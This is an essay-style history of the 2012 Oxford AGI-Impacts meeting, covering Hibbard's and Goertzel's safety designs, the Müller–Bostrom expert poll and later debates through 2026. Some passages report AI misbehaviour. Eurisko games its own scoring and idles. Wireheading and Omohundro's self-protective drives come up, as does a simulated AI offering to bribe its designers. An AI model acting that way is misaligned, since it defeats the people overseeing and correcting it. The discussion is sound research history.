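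Before averaging the scores, the agent puts each one through a concave function, which always rises but rises more slowly as scores get higher, so that helping the worst off counts for more. Hibbard doesn't say which function to use. With *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2, an invented example, raising one person from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.26 to the total, while raising another from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.14. Gains to people who are better off can still outweigh a loss to the worst off. The agent would lower one person from 0.3 to 0.1 if that raised two others from 0.7 to 0.9, because the gain of 0.28 is more than the loss of 0.26.

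Hibbard objects to the word "drives" for the dangerous behaviour that Omohundro described, and prefers "unintended instrumental actions". In this mathematical framework an agent has a utility function, a model of the world and a rule for choosing actions, but no separate drives. Whether an AI will take resources from people depends on whether doing so raises its utility function, and it will not raise a function that increases with people's health and well-being. Omohundro derived his drives from the same kind of calculation, so the disagreement is mostly about words. But Hibbard's wording makes clear that the safety of the design depends on the utility function.

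Hibbard argues that every sane person would give human extinction almost the lowest possible score, so the acting agent would not cause it as a means to something else. This holds only if the agent's model is accurate. An agent that misjudges the effects of a new technology could cause a disaster that its own utility function scores near zero. Hibbard does not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour, and he points out that the modelled people look at a future without living in it. He also wants the agent to update its utility function as people change and children are born, though he admits that this may bring new risks. He thought the greater danger was that states and companies would use powerful AI against one another, and so give it goals hostile to some people.

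Hibbard's other paper at AGI-12, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes a more modest use for the learning agent. Designers would run a proposed AI inside the learned model of the world and inspect the future it tries to bring about. The simulated AI might work out that people will see the results, and offer to serve them in the real world if they help it. Hibbard therefore makes its utility function ignore everything after a set date. Nobody sees the results until the simulation has passed that date, when the AI has nothing to gain from a bribe. He does not claim that this fully solves the problem, and he thinks the greatest risk is that users will be tempted to let the AI act for them in the real world.

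### GOLEM

Hibbard's acting agent revises its goal as people change, whereas Ben Goertzel wanted an AGI that could rewrite most of itself and still pursue its original goal. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) presents a "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture" that engineers could wrap around various AGI systems. He wanted systems that were hugely intelligent, probably beneficial and "almost surely not destructive".

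He had sketched the design in March 2010, in a blog post called *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The title comes from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its original goals. Goertzel calls a system "steadfast" if it keeps the same goals over a long period. The sketch has seven parts:

- The Goal Evaluator scores each possible future by how well it meets the goal. It stands outside the system that changes.
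- The Historical Repository stores the system's past states and actions, and what it knows of its past surroundings.
- The Operating Program controls what the system does now.
- The Predictor estimates how likely a given operating program is to lead to a given future.
- The Searcher looks for new programs.
- The Tester uses the stored history to check how well a Predictor would have done in the past.
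- The Metaprogram runs the whole process and divides computing power among the searches.

To improve itself, the system first looks for a better Predictor. The Searcher finds candidates, the Tester scores them, and the Metaprogram keeps the best. The Searcher then proposes new operating programs. The Metaprogram calculates each program's expected score from the Predictor's probabilities and the Goal Evaluator's scores, and installs the program with the highest. It can also replace the Searcher with one that finds better programs. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which restates the design, lists the parts that may stay fixed: the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the repository.

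The goal includes keeping this arrangement. If the Searcher finds a faster operating program that would delete the Goal Evaluator, the Predictor should forecast the deletion, the Goal Evaluator should give that future a low score, and the Metaprogram should then reject the program.

Goertzel conjectured that somebody could prove such a system steadfast, assuming that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He got partway through a proof in 2010. The 2014 paper offers an "informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may preserve its goals while greatly improving its intelligence. The argument seems to depend on the Predictor being good enough to recognise which programs would damage the architecture. The Tester can check the Predictor only against the past, and a system that keeps improving will evaluate programs unlike any it has run. Steadfastness would not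 guarantee progress, and Goertzel wrote in 2021 that it may be hard to show formally that the system improves at a useful rate.

GOLEM would also preserve a bad goal as reliably as a good one. Goertzel recognised this in 2010, and thought that keeping a goal fixed was probably the easier problem. It would be harder to build a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes but keeps to its original spirit, which is subjective. If a second system of the same design did the updating, it would need its own Goal Evaluator, which Goertzel called the "Chinese Grandparent". The chain has to end somewhere, perhaps with a person, fixed code or a computer-aided combination of many people's wishes. In the last case, he expected the AGI to change what people want, and so its own goals. Hibbard's use of present values prevents an agent from changing its goals this way, at least until its next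 update.

Seven months after the sketch, Goertzel wrote in his essay on the Scary Idea that he doubted anyone could prove an AGI safe. The two positions are compatible, because proving that an AGI is steadfast would not show that its goal is safe.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on the successor to OpenCog, still includes GOLEM. It quotes Goertzel as seeing no rational reason to expect such systems to end up with pathological goals such as megalomania. He suspects they would tend toward compassion, but calls this an intuition. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he also considers goals that change in a controlled way.

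### Shortcuts and learned values

Goertzel's fixed Goal Evaluator resembles a repair that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat made to Eurisko, a program he developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules and goals to make discoveries. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy describes two of its failures. One night it changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Another time, a rule earned a high rating by adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed successful ones. Lenat solved the problem by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko could not change it.

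Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls this kind of shortcut "wireheading": a machine satisfies its utility function without doing the work. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward centre and lost all interest in food and water. He expects Lenat's repair to work for early systems, but a superintelligent one might break through the protection or get somebody else to remove it.

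Many researchers, including Omohundro and Hibbard, thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent would choose not to wirehead. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would see that increasing its count of wins doesn't win any games. Yampolskiy replies that no agent can perfectly predict the results of changing itself. Even if it judged such changes with 99% accuracy, a superintelligent machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go astray immediately.

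This exaggerates how quickly the failure would happen, because few of those decisions would be about changing the AI's own goals. But if the errors are independent, 100 such changes still carry a 63% chance of at least one mistake. GOLEM keeps its Goal Evaluator separate, which removes the most direct shortcut, but it also relies on the Predictor to evaluate one rewrite after another.

An agent that never wireheads can still take an order too literally. If told to make all people happy, it might kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. Yampolskiy suggests developing an unambiguous language for such orders, though he thinks the risk of a critical mistake grows as the wording becomes more formal.

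Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent that learns its values from others instead of being given an explicit goal. AIXI seeks rewards, so it may find undesirable ways to get them. Their version values states of the world and uses rewards only to start learning. It begins as an "infant" that infers and adopts the values of the "mature" agents around it, which may be humans or other AIs. Their experiments showed that the approach was feasible in a simple artificial environment.

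Such experiments cannot show that an agent would learn human values from human behaviour, which includes mistakes and cruelty. Yampolskiy similarly doubts Dewey's earlier proposal for learned utility functions, because the agent may learn to value an undesirable target. Learning avoids the need to write values down, but an infant agent will be only as good as the agents it learns from.

### Can reason make a machine moral?

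A machine that had to become moral as it became rational would not need teachers. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hoped to prove something close to this, using an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. Roughly, Gewirth reasoned as follows:

1. An agent that acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good.
2. It cannot pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to both.
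3. Its only ground for this claim is that it acts for purposes, so it must grant the same right to every other agent that does.

An agent that rejects the conclusion contradicts itself. Philosophers dispute the argument, particularly its second step, because needing something does not obviously give anyone a right to it.

Kornai wanted to turn the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. He wanted morality to constrain AGI as mathematics does. No AGI can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its utility function, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. He estimated that safety allows no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Physicists can measure even their best-known constants to only about 12 digits, so he ruled out any physical safeguard. Because mistakes had survived for years in published mathematics, he concluded that the proof would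 have to be short and simple.

But a moral theorem would constrain only a machine that acts on what it has proved, whereas the impossibility of squaring the circle constrains every machine, whether or not it knows the proof. Kornai concedes that people live with contradictions all the time, and that an AGI might not count humans among the agents whose rights it must respect. Bostrom's opposing "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not find it foolish to spend its time computing digits of pi (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018). Kornai's slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025) still apply Gewirth's principle to AGI.

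Miles Brundage was more doubtful about machine ethics in general. His *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) argues that giving machines ethical rules or values may make good behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He adds that even a technical solution would not be enough to ensure good results for society.

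His argument applies to Kornai's plan even if the proof succeeds. A machine that accepts that it must respect everyone's freedom and well-being would still have to weigh the two in an epidemic, when a quarantine protects people's well-being by restricting their freedom. The theorem does not determine how strict the quarantine should be, and the machine still has to predict the effects of each option. Kornai could reply that he wants only to rule out the worst outcomes. But he also imagines an AGI that decides, on moral grounds, to do away with all of humanity except one family and start again. If a moral machine could reach that decision, his proof would not rule out the worst outcomes.

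### Hibbard's comparison with *Human Compatible*

The idea that AI should learn values from people reached a wider audience with *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard wrote that his paper had been largely forgotten since the prize, and that he saw Russell's agreement as a form of vindication. Russell's three principles are that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard finds all three in his two-stage design. Both men propose showing people possible futures and asking for their opinions.

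Hibbard's design matches Russell's ideas least closely in how it handles uncertainty. Russell argues that a machine unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. Hibbard's acting agent takes over only after the learning agent has chosen the single most probable model. It updates that model later, but nothing in the design makes it defer to people in the meantime. Hibbard himself criticised his work for not citing research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. He also called his weighting in favour of the worst off "a hack", though he had since justified it with the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

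In 2026, developers teach values to AI models mainly by training them on people's and other models' judgements of which answers are better. Some, including Anthropic, also train their models on written principles, although Hibbard doubted that people could write down their values accurately.

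## What participants believed and what each community did next

At the Oxford meeting, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom announced a poll on the future of AI. About ten days later they e-mailed the questions to the 111 participants, and 72 (65%) answered. Müller and Bostrom also polled three other groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- participants in "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in 2011, of whom 43 out of 88 answered (49%)
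- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, of whom 26 out of about 250 answered (10%)
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 answered

### The forecasts

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid terms such as "AGI" and "singularity", which people already associated with particular groups. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could do every office job but no manual work might meet only one of these definitions.

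Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that no major disruption held science back. They then estimated the chance that, within 2 and within 30 years of HLMI, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. These are the median answers:

| | Oxford | Thessaloniki | Greek association | Most cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |
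| 50% chance of HLMI | 2040 | 2048 | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 2065 | 2080 | 2093 | 2070 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 90% | 60% | 55% | 50% |

The Oxford group expected HLMI only eight to ten years earlier than the others did, but it was much more confident about what would follow. Even so, the median respondent gave only a 15% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. A "hard takeoff" lasting days or weeks would fall within those two years, so to be consistent, that respondent could not have given it more than 15%. The typical answer was therefore close to the view of Ben Goertzel, who called a hard takeoff improbable in his 2010 essay.

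The medians hide a great deal of disagreement. The Oxford group's mean date for a 50% chance was 2073, with a standard deviation of 144 years, because some people chose very distant dates. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who ticked "never". Across all four groups, 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never" for the 90% mark.

For the last question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table shows the mean probabilities, in per cent.

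| Outcome | Oxford | Thessaloniki | Greek association | Most cited authors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 28 | 17 | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| On balance good | 25 | 24 | 30 | 40 | 28 |
| More or less neutral | 12 | 23 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| On balance bad | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

The Oxford group put the chance of catastrophe at 24%, the highest of the four groups and three times the figure for the most cited authors. But it thought an extremely good outcome was slightly more likely. It put the combined chance of the two extremes at 52%, against 28% for the most cited authors.

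A 24% risk is eight times the 3% that Müller used as an illustration, but well short of the "highly likely" doom that Goertzel had objected to. The figure is an average, and Müller and Bostrom give no medians for this question. It would be the same if every respondent had said 24% or if about a quarter had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out.

### What the poll can show

Nobody polled the participants before the talks, so the results cannot show whether the risk researchers persuaded anyone. Some builders may have raised their estimates of the risk after hearing their arguments, while others may have arrived already worried, as some of the AGI community had been for years.

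Müller and Bostrom also did not separate builders from risk researchers. If the risk researchers gave catastrophe 50% on average, an invented figure, and the builders gave it 8%, as the most cited authors did, 27 of the 72 respondents would have to be risk researchers to bring the average up to 24%. If the builders gave it 20%, only about ten would. The published averages are consistent with both cases, so they don't show whether the builders were fairly relaxed or seriously worried.

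Answering was also voluntary, the Oxford participants knew who was asking, and sceptics had less reason to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To test for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 of the most cited authors, and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the people who hadn't replied expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to be conclusive. Müller and Bostrom did not do this with the Oxford group, which they thought was already biased in the opposite direction.

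Müller and Bostrom call the Oxford and Thessaloniki groups "theoretical" and the other two groups they surveyed "technical". The label is misleading for the Oxford group, because they also write that the vast majority of its participants did technical work. Readers who relied on it might conclude that only philosophers worried about catastrophe.

The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so it strongly influenced the overall estimate of a 31% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) turns out bad or extremely bad. If each group counted equally, that estimate would fall to 28%, and the estimate for catastrophe alone would fall from 18% to 14%.

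### Earlier polls and the position in 2026

Two earlier polls covered similar audiences. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference, on paper and not anonymously. The dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, and their 35 respondents gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. The 2012 figure of 2040 is ten years earlier than the 2011 one and about the same as in 2009, but the samples are too small and the questions too different to show a trend.

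The AGI community looks unusual compared with a broader audience. At a 2006 Dartmouth conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of 123 respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". Worry about AI is older than either community that met in Oxford. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

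Experts have since come to expect human-level AI sooner. Sandberg reports that AI experts in Katja Grace's 2017 survey expected it within a few decades, with a non-trivial chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023 gave earlier dates.

The Oxford group's 10% date, 2022, passed without HLMI, as one should usually expect of a 10% forecast. By September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said he thought so too. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, the organisation behind the AGI conferences, examined the evidence and pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test.

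One result it covers comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a program into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. The program has to work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. The benchmark doesn't test most human professions, many of which need manual skill. But so much progress 14 years before 2040 suggests the Oxford median was, if anything, too late.

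The respondents were less successful at predicting which methods would matter most. Asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48% of all respondents chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets. Large neural networks trained on very large datasets later produced most of the progress. The groups differed significantly on only one method, whole brain emulation, chosen by 46% of the Oxford group and none of the most cited authors.

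### Müller's closing notes

In one of two closing notes to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller observes that no author in the volume used the word "singularity" to describe the future of AI, and that only one of the 39 submissions had it in the title. The word is a common name for a point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction. Müller judged it "pretty much discredited in academic circles", apart from a debate started by the philosopher David Chalmers. He associated it with fervour, and with predictions like Ray Kurzweil's that equate computing power with intelligence.

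He also mentions that the Singularity Institute had changed its name, but this is weak evidence of academic disrepute. According to its December 2012 newsletter, the institute had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations.

In his second note, on method, Müller challenged much of what the other speakers had assumed. Plans to make a superintelligence friendly or keep it confined usually treat it as an agent with goals, rather like a person. Müller thought it might have neither individuality nor goals. Critics such as Dreyfus and John Searle, and later work in cognitive science, had given reasons to doubt that AI would develop into a full agent. Müller also asked whether anything can have goals, as opposed to a technical utility function, without being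 able to feel pain and pleasure. If not, a superintelligence with goals would deserve moral consideration.

He thought people could say little without assuming agency. Intelligence is not a single quantity, so calling a system "intelligent" reveals little about it. People may also be unable to understand something far more intelligent than they are. He feared that the field's efforts could look like "theological speculation", but he still thought cautious progress was better than none.

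Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, later developed the doubt about agency. According to Sandberg, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that many tasks do not need a system with goals, and that a collection of AI services could provide the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the risks. Developers have still built systems that act like agents, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on finding a goal and planning to reach it. Such systems have also weakened Müller's worry about method. Researchers had no such systems to experiment on in 2012, but they can now test how a model behaves when it faces shutdown, though they still have to guess how far the results apply to a superintelligence.

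### FHI after the meeting

In September 2013, FHI held another large AI conference in Oxford, Philosophy and Theory of AI, with Stuart Russell as keynote speaker. Müller and Bostrom received comments there on their poll. They had told respondents that Bostrom would use the answers in *Superintelligence*, so the poll directly links the 2012 meeting to the book. A manuscript of the book was already circulating in January 2011, so the meeting cannot have prompted it.

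*Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and FHI's income rose sharply. Its researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew to about 40 staff and started a programme on AI governance, which became an independent organisation in 2021. By then the university's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped FHI from raising funds or hiring. The faculty later decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but does not give the faculty's side.

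Sandberg's final report on FHI covers the 2012 meeting in two sentences, describing it as the second Winter Intelligence Conference, held in parallel with AGI-12. It does not credit any later work to the meeting. According to a comment under *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, FHI was too busy with new projects to hold a conference in winter 2013 but expected to continue every two years, though this was not "set in stone". The report names no Winter Intelligence Conference after 2012, so the Oxford meeting was probably the last.

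Some of the people involved continued in AI safety. Miles Brundage, who spoke at AGI-Impacts on the limits of machine ethics, was first author on an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which came out of an FHI workshop. In 2016 FHI's Stuart Armstrong wrote a paper on safely interruptible agents with Laurent Orseau, a regular contributor to the AGI conferences. A joint meeting might encourage this kind of collaboration, but Sandberg does not say how this one began.

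### Safety at the AGI conferences

According to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page*, Bill Hibbard became a research associate of the Singularity Institute during AGI-12, where he won the institute's prize for safe AI design. Their relationship began before the meeting. His two papers built on the institute's work, and a public dialogue with its director, Luke Muehlhauser, had partly inspired them. That December, the institute announced a shift from building a movement to doing research. Its stated reason was that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, and it did not mention Oxford.

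The next AGI conference, AGI-13, met in Beijing from 31 July to 3 August 2013. Its programme lists workshops on formal methods and probability and special sessions on robotics and on AGI in Asia, but no session on risk or safety. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov's contribution to AGI-Impacts had proposed an agent that learns values from others, but in Beijing they spoke about induction and uncertainty. Goertzel gave or co-wrote several talks, none with a title that mentions risk. *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers' account (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013), does not mention it either. These sources show no sign that the Oxford meeting had made safety a more regular part of the series by the following year.

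Some of the theorists later took up safety research. Marcus Hutter, whose ideal agent AIXI was the starting point for several of the safety papers, taught a tutorial at AGI-13 and co-wrote the *AGI Safety Literature Review* in 2018.

By 2026 the AGI conferences were giving the subject more attention. The AGI Society's *Events* page lists AGI-26 in San Francisco from 27 to 30 July. It names Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who edited the AGI-12 proceedings together. One of the conference's three themes was the social and ethical implications of future systems, according to Invezz's *agi 26 brings top researchers together to debate future of ai* (2026). On their site, AGI Conference (2026), the organisers promised discussion of how to guide AGI systems "both cognitively and ethically". By then the subject was prominent far outside the AGI community, so the new theme may not have resulted from the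 2012 meeting.

### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

Few attendees wrote about the discussions in Oxford. Kornai's research group in Hungary posted a notice, *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (SZTAKI, 2013), which names the subject and announces his paper but describes no debate. In *Superintelligence*, a review with the same main title as Bostrom's book, Ben Goertzel (2015) writes that the best line of AGI-Impacts came from his father, Ted Goertzel, who asked whether philosophers had ever averted a major human tragedy by philosophising. Ben Goertzel's answer was "Of course not", though he admits that Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research as a fairly direct result of Bostrom's book.

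The review divides the position of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky into six claims:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible under known physics.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict what such a machine will become.
4. An AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably lose them.
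5. It will most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values.
6. Quite likely, this will end the human race.

Goertzel broadly accepts the first four and partly accepts the fifth, but he doubts the sixth. He acknowledges that this puts him much closer to Bostrom than to most people.

Goertzel disputes the sixth claim on the grounds that real AGIs will not be a random selection from all possible minds. People will build, teach and work with them, and this should influence what they come to value. Bostrom can imagine a superintelligence with any goal, but that is little evidence about which goals are likely. Goertzel concedes that an AI could learn the wrong lessons, so human teaching does not guarantee a good result.

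He also disputes Omohundro's claim that advanced systems will protect themselves and their goals. He argues that in a struggle between AGIs, a system free to create a successor quite unlike itself would beat one that insisted on preserving its identity. The objection is reasonable but not very reassuring, because the winning successors would still need resources and might care even less about humans.

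In the review, Goertzel departed from GOLEM, the architecture he had published a year earlier to keep an AGI's goals fixed while it rewrote itself. He wrote that an AGI configured to keep pursuing its original goals, no matter what, would not truly develop in the way a child does when it becomes interested in new things. He hoped instead for AGIs that are cooperative by nature and outgrow their first goals. That would avoid locking in a bad goal, but it would give up the stability GOLEM was meant to provide.

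Goertzel preferred open development to Bostrom's suggestion of a closely controlled international project. He suspected that a dictator or terrorist group using open code would progress more slowly than the wider scientific community. He also believed that pursuing AGI would do more good than harm, but presented both views as intuitions that nobody could prove or disprove.

### Goertzel and the slowdown debate

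Goertzel has continued to meet researchers who disagree with him. BGI Summit's *BGI 25* (2025) claims more than 1,100 participants, in person and online, for the 2024 Beneficial AGI Summit. He chaired the next summit, in October 2025. The SingularityNET Foundation's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote about wireheading for the AGI-Impacts volume, as a speaker. An attendee's report, Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025), describes people from many backgrounds who all wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity, which is a narrower range of opinion than one that includes people who want nobody to build advanced AI.

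Goertzel's view of the strongest warnings has changed little. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his response to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he recalls that Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about how to make it good for everyone. By the Oxford meeting, the two had been having this argument for twelve years.

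In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly backed the proposal, as did Demis Hassabis, more cautiously. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, called the proposal "dubious" and the thesis of Yudkowsky's book "extremely incorrect". Two months later Altman and Brockman went further. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.
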